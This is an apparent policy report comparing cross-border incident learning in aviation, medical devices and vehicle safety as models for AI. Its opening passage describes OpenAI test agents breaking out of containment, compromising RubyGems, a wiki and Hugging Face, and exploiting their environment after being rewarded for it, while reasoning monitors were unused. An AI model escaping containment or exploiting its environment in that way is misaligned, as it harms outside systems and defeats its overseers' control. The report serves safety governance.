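The companies published the main lessons from the Hugging Face incident, so those lessons reached other countries without help from any reporting law. A developer in Brazil could read OpenAI's technical report as soon as an official in California could. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, passed on Hugging Face's notice on 21 July in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). The OECD's public incident monitor also has an entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

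OpenAI's account was also far more useful than the short statement that California's law would have required. Three of its findings suggest changes that any developer could make:

- Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Developers should therefore give agents an acceptable way to give up.
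- Agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later test when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup of its public product. Internal tests may need some of the same protections.
- OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents during training for exploiting their environment, which may have taught them to do it again.

When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and advised other companies to have a locally run model ready before an attack.

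All of this depended on two companies' willingness to publish, which Küsters calls a weak foundation for security. Companies disclosed much less about RubyGems and Gemini's intrusions. Identical laws in every country would not have changed that if they used California's threshold.

Delay probably did more harm than the differences between laws. The first message on OpenAI's internal board dates from 12 May, and OpenAI's agents used RubyGems that month and took over the wiki around the same time. If OpenAI had understood these events and published an account in June, other developers could have looked for the same behaviour, and OpenAI might have stopped the tests before its agents reached Hugging Face. American guidance on control incidents, issued later, would have recommended telling the government about at least some of this. But a company can report only what its staff recognise as important,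 and at OpenAI the right people did not hear about the early signs.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying what these agents had done. Küsters doubts that such monitoring can produce reliable alerts across millions of records. His example is weaker than it first appeared, since OpenAI later explained that it had not been running these monitors on the test. But the alert of 27 June supports his broader concern, because staff saw it and let the test continue.

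The outside investigation was too limited to explain such decisions. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew, Mission Local reports. So other developers have good independent evidence about what the agents did in the week of the attack, but only OpenAI's own account of why people missed the warnings in May and June. GovAI notes that EU law would not have filled this gap, because it does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

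Divided rules did cause some problems. OpenAI emailed a public inbox, which suggests that it had no established contact in the Australian government. An agreed list of contacts would have solved that, but it would not have made the company write any sooner. The wiki incident is a stronger example, because the Commission has OpenAI's report and regulators elsewhere have no right to see it. They have to rely on what the researchers found from outside and what OpenAI has chosen to say.

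## Investigating an accident together: aviation

After a plane crash, investigators from several countries usually work on one inquiry, and the foreign investigators have a right to take part. Nobody has that right after an AI failure. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach could do so only because OpenAI let them.

The right comes from *Annex 13* to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The annexes are issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. States must follow the standards in an annex unless they notify ICAO that they cannot, while its recommended practices are only desirable. ICAO cannot fine a state that ignores either.

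### Who leads and who may attend

The country where the accident happened leads the inquiry. It must promptly notify four other countries, even if it does not yet have all the details, and each of them may appoint an accredited representative:

- the state of registry, where the owner registered the aircraft;
- the state of the operator, usually the airline's home country;
- the state of design, which has authority over the company responsible for the design;
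- the state of manufacture, where final assembly took place.

Suppose an aircraft designed in France, assembled in Germany, registered in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline crashes in India. India leads the investigation, and the other four countries can each send a representative. One country often fills several of these roles.

Representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders, receive copies of all relevant documents and join the discussions about causes. The airline and the manufacturer can send experts, who work as advisers under their own country's representative so that investigators can use their knowledge of the aircraft without letting them run the inquiry.

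A country whose citizens died has fewer rights. It may send an expert to visit the site, see facts approved for public release, follow the investigation's progress and receive the final report.

In return, representatives must hand over all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the inquiry's progress or findings without the leading state's consent. ICAO adds that they may still report to their own governments so those governments can act on a danger. That way, if the representative from the state of design learns of a cracked part, regulators there can order inspections long before anyone publishes a report.

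If the state responsible for leading an investigation does nothing, the others may ask in writing to take over. After 30 days without a reply, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information it has, but this does not give it access to the crash site. When investigators cannot place an accident in any country's territory, as with many crashes at sea, the state of registry leads.

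### Why investigators do not assign blame

The sole objective of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts and regulators may still punish people, but in separate proceedings. Investigators must not publish the names of those involved, and their recommendations must never create a presumption of blame.

The leading state also has to protect cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and the investigators' own analysis from other uses, such as a prosecution. ICAO's reason is that people might otherwise stop speaking openly. However, a designated national authority can release these records if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

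Near misses can lead to a full investigation too. In aviation, a "serious incident" is one in which there was a high probability of an accident. The EU AI Act uses the term in almost the opposite sense. The difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving any aircraft over 2,250 kg, which includes all airliners.

### Deadlines

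| Step | Deadline | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary report to the states involved and ICAO, for aircraft over 2,250 kg | 30 days after the accident | Yes |
| Public preliminary report, if the accident draws heightened attention | 30 days after the accident | Recommended |
| Comments by the states involved on the draft final report | 30 days, or 60 on request | Yes |
| Public final report | As soon as possible, and within 12 months "if possible" | Yes |
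| Public interim statement, if there is no final report | Each anniversary | Yes |
| Reply from a state that receives a safety recommendation | 90 days | Yes |

Investigators can recommend action before they finish the final report. If they find something dangerous in the first week, they must warn the appropriate authorities, including those abroad.

Many final reports are published very late or never. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found a published final report for only 48% of accidents since 2018, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common cause of delay, since some states suspend the safety inquiry or withhold evidence from it until prosecutors have finished. So learning is less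 separate from blame in practice than in the treaty.

### Reporting smaller events in the United States

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to NASA. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

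A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may call for more detail. They then return the strip as proof of filing and remove identifying details from the report. If a report describes an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Anyone, including a foreign airline, can search the database of reports.

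The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from a source other than the pilot's report, but it will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first in five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report honest mistakes quickly, which probably contributes as much to the volume of reports as goodwill does.

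ASRS is one of many sources. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of staff. The FAA's database of wildlife collisions also draws on at least ten reporting systems besides its main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the database's reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already submitted, so a duplicate report can contain something new.

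### Reporting smaller events in the European Union

The EU makes much of this reporting compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, engineers, controllers and other listed staff must report specified events within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours from learning of the event to tell the national authority. If the event reveals a safety risk, the employer sends its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and normally sends its final analysis within three months.

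For example, a pilot who has trouble with the controls on 1 June must report it by 4 June. If she reports it that day, the airline has until 7 June to inform the authority, until 4 July to send a first analysis and, in principle, until 4 September to finish it.

National authorities remove personal details and copy the reports into a common database, the European Central Repository. Aviation regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU have full access to it. Airlines and manufacturers can request information relevant to their work, and those outside the EU apply to the European Commission. The AI Act, by contrast, gives member states no general right to see each other's reports.

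These reports can be combined because authorities describe events in shared codes that are compatible with ADREP, ICAO's worldwide accident data system. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the details investigators enter in ADREP include the aircraft model, the phase of flight and the category of occurrence, such as loss of control. Keeping ADREP consistent takes continuous work. *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026) describes two expert groups that support it, one with 47 members from 18 countries and five organisations.

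The EU regulation also protects people who file reports. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and states must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can still override the limit on state proceedings.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

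On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused its flight control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the instructions in the pilots' manual. This crash is a more useful example for AI than most because the weakness was in software that every 737 MAX carried.

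The day before the crash, a different crew on the same aircraft met the same failure, cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail, and landed safely. They recorded some of the warnings in the aircraft's log, but not the continuous stall warning or the procedure they had used. The mechanics therefore treated a lesser problem, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened. Indonesia's investigators later listed these omissions among the factors that contributed to the crash.

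The cause of the crash became known abroad very quickly. Indonesia led the inquiry, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) represented the United States, where the aircraft was designed, with help from Boeing and the FAA. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA ordered American operators to add instructions for handling the failure to their manuals, and regulators elsewhere followed. Boeing described MCAS by name to airlines a few days later. Indonesia's preliminary report, published within 30 days, included the near miss. By the end of November, airlines everywhere could know which sensor had failed, what the software did and which switches would stop it.

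On 10 March 2019, the same software pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

The second crash happened mainly because the remedy after the first was too weak. While Boeing rewrote the software, the FAA let the aircraft fly and relied on pilots to recognise the problem amid several alarms and respond within seconds. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

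Foreign regulators also lacked the FAA's own risk estimate. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing. Annex 13 requires states to give investigators relevant information on request, but it does not require a regulator to send its risk estimates to its counterparts abroad. A regulator in Addis Ababa or Brussels who had seen the estimate might well have grounded the aircraft.

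In November 2018, an American captain complained to ASRS, the reporting system for pilots, that the MAX manual was badly inadequate. Other pilots reported that the nose had unexpectedly dropped, but the autopilot was on in those cases, so the cause was probably different from that of the crashes. *The Dallas Morning News* found the reports in the public database after the second crash. Collecting candid reports had not been enough to change the decision to keep the plane flying.

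After the second crash, regulators abroad stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, before investigators had read the flight recorders. The United States followed on 13 March. The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to review how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete and integrated function. China took part in this review during its trade war with the United States, so a similar review of an American AI model may be possible, even if it is hard to imagine today.

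Indonesia published its final report four days before the first anniversary of its crash. Ethiopia took until December 2022, and the NTSB then complained that the report did not adequately cover the crew's performance or properly include the NTSB's comments. The state leading an investigation must either amend its draft to reflect such comments or, if the other state wishes, append them. The NTSB published its comments itself, so readers could at least see where the two sides disagreed.

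To prevent the second crash, regulators would have had to share their judgement of the danger, not just more information about the mechanism, and at least one of them would have had to be willing to act on that judgement before the manufacturer's home country did.

### The China Eastern crash

Learning was much less successful after the crash of China Eastern Flight 5735. The Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. It was a domestic flight by a Chinese airline, so China was the state of occurrence, registry and operator. The United States took part as the state of design and manufacture. Thomas (2022) reports that the NTSB sent three investigators and helped download the cockpit voice recorder in Washington. A small team from Boeing also went to China.

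China issued a preliminary report on time (Aviation Today, 2026) and said it had found nothing abnormal about the aircraft, the crew or the weather. That May, American news reports suggested that someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane deliberately. According to Fortune (2022), China's aviation regulator replied that the American officials involved had denied giving information to the media. An expert quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, pointed to the treaty's ban on releasing draft reports without consent.

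The regulator's last substantial update, in March 2024, still gave no cause for the crash, as Caixin's *Cause of Deadly Crash Flight MU5735 Still a Mystery Two Years On* (2024) reports. The regulator did not issue the interim statement that Annex 13 requires on either of the next two anniversaries. The Star's *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026) covers the second. The regulator also refused a request for information about the inquiry on national security grounds, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*.

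The most informative document came from the United States. According to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, a post on an aviation blog, an anonymous Chinese citizen filed a request under the American freedom of information law in January 2026. About three months later, the NTSB responded with a 33-page report on the recorders, completed in July 2022. Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) explains that the report shows both fuel levers moving to the cutoff position at 29,000 feet and both engines shutting down.

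The levers lock in place, so somebody probably moved them on purpose. The control wheel also moved back and forth. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that this "has the earmarks of a struggle", but that the data are not conclusive. The data also stop at 26,000 feet, when the flight data recorder lost power. The voice recorder kept running on a battery, but it is up to China to release what it captured, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's copy of the AP story. China had not published a final report by May 2026.

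It is unclear whether China agreed to the NTSB's release. Annex 13 forbids a state to disclose another country's recorder data without express consent. In such deadlocks, the recommended route is for a participating state to ask to publish a statement on safety issues, and to publish it if it gets no answer within 30 days. That route might have produced a warning years earlier. The NTSB's release instead depended on a private citizen's request and a domestic law that many countries lack.

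Official findings would have been useful to other airlines even if the aircraft had no fault. If a pilot crashed the plane deliberately, they would want to know whether anyone had missed warning signs and whether a different crew arrangement could have helped. China Eastern reportedly changed the mix of senior and junior pilots in its cockpits soon after the crash, but airlines elsewhere had no official findings on which to base a similar decision.

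ICAO strengthened the rules in March 2026 after investigations linked to suspected deliberate interference had stalled or ended without a report. Under the revised rules, which apply from November 2028, a state with a conflict of interest may hand an inquiry to another country or invite ICAO to observe it. Both measures are optional, so a government that wants to stay silent about an accident can probably still do so.

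### What AI developers and regulators could copy

Some of aviation's success depends on conditions that AI only partly shares. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so investigators know which company to contact, and one regulator can order a repair across a whole fleet. Few companies develop frontier models, too, and each can change a model on its own servers faster than Boeing could change MCAS. But nobody can recall an open-source model that thousands of firms have already downloaded.

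Crashes are also hard to miss, whereas an AI agent can break into a system without anyone noticing for months. A duty to notify other countries has no effect until someone discovers the break-in. Aviation's routine reporting is therefore probably a better model for most AI failures than its crash investigations.

Choosing a country to lead the investigation would be harder. Imagine that a German company's agent, built on an American model and running on servers in Ireland, deletes a hospital's records in Brazil. Brazil is the obvious state of occurrence, but its investigators would find little evidence there, because the activity logs would be in Ireland and the model would be under American control. The model developer's home country could lead instead, following the rule for crashes at sea. This would be practical, but it would put the United States or China in charge of most investigations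 into their own leading companies, and the China Eastern case shows what can happen when one state holds most of the roles.

I would be better to separate the lead from the duty to secure evidence.

Brazil could lead the investigation, while Ireland and the United States preserved the logs and gave Brazil's investigators access to them. Annex 13 has included a version of this arrangement since 26 November 2026, when it began to cover remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot's station can be in a different country from the crash, and the lead investigator is entitled to unhampered access to the station, the data link and the recordings. The rule is too new to have a track record.

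National laws could achieve the most without a treaty in preserving evidence. Regulators require airliners to carry crash-proof recorders, whereas OpenAI's staff accidentally erased the agents' message board when they rebuilt a crashed system. A law could require developers to keep tamper-proof logs and a copy of the exact model and its instructions. Investigators could then run the same model through the same task thousands of times, an advantage that aviation investigators don't have.

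A country could also set up its own version of ASRS for AI, with an independent operator that removes names from reports. Removing names might not hide the developer of an unreleased frontier model, because so few companies build them. ASRS also protects individuals but not manufacturers, so a similar system would encourage an engineer to describe a mistake but would not reassure her employer. For this reason, proposals for AI include safe harbours for companies.

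The right to attend a foreign inquiry is the hardest feature to copy, because governments must agree to it before the accident. Two countries could start with an agreement that covers only serious cases and lets each send a representative to the other's inquiries, with a technical adviser from the developer. They would have to agree in advance who may publish the findings if the country leading the inquiry does not.

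## Describing failures in common codes: medical devices

Medical device failures are far too common for several countries to investigate each one together, as they can with plane crashes, which are rare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone receives more than two million reports a year, and regulators in other countries keep their own records.

According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Medical device regulators addressed the second problem by agreeing on a common list of codes. Each country keeps its own law on what companies must report, but companies can describe a failure in the same terms everywhere.

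The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group whose members include the United States, the EU and China, maintains the list of codes but cannot make any member use them.

### Three reporting laws

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the American rules, which date from 1995. The EU's rules are in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and China's are in measures on adverse event monitoring that took effect in January 2019. The table shows the manufacturer's main duties.

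| | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is reportable | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death, a serious decline in health or a serious public health threat | Events that caused, or may cause, death or serious injury |
| Ordinary deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 20 days |
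| After a death | 30 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Urgent danger | 5 working days, if the company must act to prevent substantial harm to public health | 2 days for a serious public health threat | 12 hours for a cluster of cases |
| Events abroad | Reportable if the company sells the same or a similar device in the United States | Corrective action abroad is reportable if the EU has the same device and may share the problem | Deaths and serious injuries within 30 days; restrictions or recalls abroad within 24 hours |

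Unlike the EU AI Act, all three laws cover some near misses. They are also the main source of official reports on medical AI in Europe, because the AI Act requires makers of AI devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

The last row matters most for learning across borders. Suppose a South Korean company sells the same scan-reading program in the United States, the EU, China and Brazil. In Brazil the program misses a tumour, and the delay seriously injures the patient. The company has 30 days to report the injury to the American and Chinese regulators. It does not have to report the injury to European regulators, but if it corrects the program in Brazil because of a flaw that the European copies share, it must report the correction to them. European regulators may therefore not learn of the problem until the company decides that the program needs correcting.

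Each government did this without a treaty, by requiring companies to report events elsewhere as a condition of access to its market. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, the AI Act and China's cybersecurity measures have no equivalent rule for foreign incidents, but adding one would probably be easier than persuading governments to exchange reports.

### Seven groups of codes

In February, IMDRF (2026) published a guide for the manufacturers and hospital staff who choose the codes. A complete report has at least one code from each of seven groups:

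- A: the problem that people observed with the device;
- G: the component involved;
- E: the patient's symptoms or condition;
- F: the consequences for the patient, such as a longer operation;
- B: how the manufacturer investigated;
- C: what the investigation found;
- D: the manufacturer's conclusion about the root cause.

Longer codes are more specific. A0908 means an incorrect or imprecise result, and A090804 means a false positive. A regulator can count every wrong result by adding up the reports whose codes begin with A0908, even if only some reporters knew enough to choose a more specific code.

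Separate groups of codes cover observations and explanations. If the battery in an implant runs down early, the first report records that problem and names the battery. When the manufacturer later traces the drain to a faulty capacitor, it adds the capacitor and the cause but keeps the original problem in the record. Someone abroad can then find the case by searching for either early battery failure or faulty capacitors, even if they know only one of them.

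Reporters can also use codes to state that they have insufficient information or that an investigation is still under way. These codes show regulators that nobody forgot to fill in a field. However, they also mean that a fully coded report can contain almost no information, since a manufacturer can file one knowing only which device failed.

Countries have adopted the codes to different degrees. In self-assessments that IMDRF (2026) published in September, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and seven others said they applied the codes in full, while China, Russia and Argentina said they did so in part. China's regulator, NMPA, had given the same answer in *Implementation of IMDRF document in China* (2025). Partial adoption can mean leaving out some codes or applying them to fewer products, so Chinese data may not match American data even where both use the same terms.

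American and European regulators built the codes into their existing systems. The FDA's electronic reporting system accepts them, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System*. Casus Consulting, an advisory firm, says that reports of serious incidents in Europe must include the codes for device problems.

IMDRF also has a common format for exchanging reports. It lists the United States and the EU as having fully adopted the format and China as not having adopted it. The OECD's template for AI incidents is meant to do something similar to the codes, but no regulator requires companies to use it.

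### Coding a missed case of pneumonia

One example in IMDRF's guide concerns AI. A hospital uses a program that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia so that doctors look at those images first. The program fails to flag the X-ray of a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease. Treatment starts late, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

The manufacturer finds that its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The program had classified certain cloudy patterns, common in people with chronic lung disease, as normal. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

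The guide codes the case as follows:

| Group | Codes |
| --- | --- |
| Device problem | A090803: false negative result |
| Component | G02008: computer software |
| Symptoms or condition | E0733: pneumonia |
| Consequences | F13: misdiagnosis; F04: delay to diagnosis; F05: delay to treatment; F30: disease progression; F07: exacerbation of an existing condition |
| Type of investigation | B24: review of the event log; B15: analysis of information from the user or a third party |
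| Findings | C1010: problem with AI training or validation |
| Conclusion | D19: cause traced to AI training or validation |

An engineer in Japan who saw only these codes would learn that the program had missed a disease because of a problem with its training. American state laws on frontier AI require less, since developers don't have to report the cause.

However, the manufacturer chooses the codes for the findings and the conclusion. It has a reason to prefer "user error" to "training problem", and most readers abroad could not check its choice.

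### What the codes leave out

None of the codes in the example shows that an update caused the failure. A coder could add a term from the group for software problems, but that term would not identify version 2.3 or what the update had changed. A hospital still running version 2.2 would have no reason to worry, and one running version 2.3 might solve the problem by going back to the older version. The written description accompanying the codes can include the version, but an analyst who searches thousands of reports by code would not find it.

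The codes also do not identify which patients the program served badly. D19 would be correct whether the training data included too few children or too few people with dark skin. Three regulators could each receive one report with the same codes and be unable to tell whether the reports described the same flaw.

Changes in the patient population after a device goes on sale are even harder to record. Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when doctors treating older men who are not obese use a program trained on obese younger men. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their health changes, so the same test result no longer indicates the same risk. Either can make a program less accurate without any malfunction in the usual sense.

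Often no single case reveals the problem. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. If one patient is healthy, the program may still be right, because it allowed for a 20% chance of that. But if only 30 of the 100 have the disease, the program is badly miscalibrated, since about 80 should have it. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has nothing to report, so the problem doesn't get coded.

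Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send regulators an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. They also want manufacturers to compare results for similar patients and test performance in different groups. These measures would catch some problems that individual reports miss, although a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

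IMDRF adds new codes cautiously. Its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the group received 380 change requests in the 2025 cycle and accepted 128. According to the release notes (IMDRF, 2026), the resulting release added 28 terms for symptoms and conditions but none for device problems. Caution is reasonable because every new term makes it harder to compare this year's reports with earlier ones.

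Other IMDRF work deals directly with updates and changing performance. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate steps for monitoring a device in use and evaluating its real-world performance. In August, IMDRF published a document on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes changes to a device before making them. These plans could give regulators a record of updates to compare with incident reports.

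### Alerts between regulators

Codes help analysts find patterns in large numbers of reports. For urgent concerns, regulators write to each other. IMDRF's *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Criteria and Report Form* (2025) sets out how. The exchange covers significant concerns and possible trends that have not yet led to a recall, and a regulator can use it in three situations:

1. A device has seriously endangered public health, or very probably will, in a way that its designers did not anticipate. Nobody has to have died or suffered an injury, if a repeat could cause either.
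2. A problem is significantly more frequent than the manufacturer's file or experience with similar devices would suggest, and it poses a serious threat.
3. The regulator wants to ask others about a device, or tell them something about it, because a serious threat may affect their countries too.

One example is an HIV test, used worldwide, that can give false negatives without its built-in control detecting the error. Some countries use the test to screen donated blood. Regulators should not send an alert about a single incident unless the incident has clear implications for public health.

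The sender decides whether an alert is confidential. Confidential alerts go only to regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the sender. Non-confidential alerts go to every participant, but nobody may release their contents without the sender's permission. Hospitals and patients have to wait for a recall or a public safety notice.

The 2025 list of participants has 27 entries, including the United States, the European Commission, many European countries and China. China joined in 2019 (Brennan, 2019, *China Joins IMDRF's Safety Information Exchange Program*). Participants were already saying then that they needed more confidentiality arrangements with each other. As a member, China therefore receives every non-confidential alert, but its regulator would receive a confidential American alert only if it had such an arrangement with the US regulator.

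The form has a field for the software version, so an alert could include what the codes leave out in the pneumonia case. A sender can also attach data on individual incidents in IMDRF's common format. The exchange takes place entirely by email, and its secretariat checks reference numbers and attachments but does not assess the danger.

Some of the exchange's rules slow recipients. A regulator that receives an alert may contact the manufacturer only if the sender agrees. This rule protects confidential information and keeps a second regulator from disrupting an investigation, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the sender's judgement. The exchange also sets no deadline for sending an alert. Once a regulator takes action against a manufacturer over a critical threat, it should tell all participants, including those that could not see the original alert.

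### What American reports on AI devices contain

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues matched these reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a system that identifies microorganisms (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275). These products are not necessarily more dangerous than others, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may have been unusually diligent about reporting.

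Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These gaps are serious for AI because a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill the gaps. In one case, the maker of a glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help its staff find the fault.

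The classification was unreliable too. Reporters had labelled 857 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, the written account indicated no link to the device. In another case, a program that analyses blood flow to the heart gave a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The maker concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake, but the database still lists the event as an injury. Conversely, a patient monitoring platform reportedly failed twice to send emergency alerts. Neither failure severely harmed a patient, and a search for injuries would miss both.

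In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the common codes to combine American and European evidence. They started with 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They translated the American reports into IMDRF's codes and collected safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries. Two researchers independently coded the 179 notices that remained after duplicates were removed. Their agreement was good (kappa 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But they used only the 27 broadest categories, and busy hospital staff choosing among more detailed codes would probably agree less often.

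| Where the researchers found a report or notice | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both the United States and Europe | 16 | 8 |
| Europe only | 25 | 7 |
| United States only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

An analyst who looked only at MAUDE would have found nothing on the 25 devices in the second row. The common codes therefore made useful foreign evidence available without any change in American or European law. But not all the European safety notices are early warnings. Such notices announce corrective action, so some may have announced the same decision as the American recall.

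The last row is more worrying because it shows that about half of the recalled devices had no matching report or notice in either place. The researchers searched by product and company names, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, common codes can help only when someone has reported the problem.

Problems with how people used a device were associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, after adjusting for other factors. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.97 to 10.71. Reports coded as having insufficient information were associated with a rate 3.1 times as high, with a similarly wide range. If that association is real, regulators should follow up such reports.

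### An implant that left the European market first

Regulators can agree on what a device does to patients and still disagree about whether to withdraw it. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system. The World Health Organization recognised the cancer as a distinct disease in 2016, which gave regulators around the world a common name for the harm, as a shared code does. They also knew that most cases involved textured implants.

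Allergan's certificate to sell its textured Biocell implants in Europe expired in December 2018. The French certification body had asked for more data before it would renew the certificate, and France's medicines regulator told Allergan to recall its remaining stock. Allergan stopped selling the implants throughout Europe but said the decision was not based on new safety evidence. It continued to sell them in the United States.

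In early May 2019 the FDA said that textured implants did not meet the legal standard for a ban. Canada suspended Allergan's licence for Biocell later that month. On 24 July the FDA asked Allergan to recall the implants. The agency had counted 573 cases of the cancer worldwide, 481 of them in patients with Allergan implants, and 33 deaths. Allergan then recalled the implants around the world, seven months after the European withdrawal.

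The two legal systems placed the burden of proof on different parties. A European certificate lasts at most five years, so Allergan had to satisfy the certification body again. American approval does not expire, and the FDA needed evidence to justify removing a product already on sale. Its caution was defensible, because the cancer was rare and many women had chosen these implants. More codes or faster alerts would not have changed either country's standard. A company whose AI model lost access to the European market for lack of safety data could keep selling it elsewhere.

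Foreign reports eventually influenced the American decision. The FDA's July count included cases from other countries and had risen by 116 cases and 24 deaths since the agency's previous update earlier that year.

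## Carrying vehicle safety findings across borders

American regulators knew that Allergan had stopped selling its implants in Europe, but they did not know in 1999 that Ford was replacing tyres in the Gulf.

That August, Ford began replacing the Firestone tyres on its Explorer sport utility vehicles in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries. Treads had been peeling off at speed, and some of the vehicles had rolled over. Ford extended the replacements to Malaysia and Thailand in February 2000 and to Venezuela in May. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation that month, and Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres in August. NHTSA eventually received complaints attributing 271 American deaths to the tyres.

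No American law required either company to tell NHTSA about the replacements abroad. The companies blamed local conditions such as heat, high speeds and underinflated tyres, which probably did make failures more likely, although Arizona and Texas are hot too. A Ford memo from March 1999, which congressional investigators later released, suggests another reason the companies didn't tell NHTSA. Firestone's lawyers had reservations about offering Saudi customers new tyres, partly because they thought someone would then have to notify the American government.

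In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 tread failures. That was few compared with the millions of tyres in use, and NHTSA did not open an investigation. A replacement campaign abroad would have been harder to dismiss, because it would have shown that the manufacturer considered the failures serious enough to pay for new tyres.

### The duty to report foreign campaigns

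Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on 1 November 2000. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns* (2002) put the Act's rules on foreign campaigns into effect.

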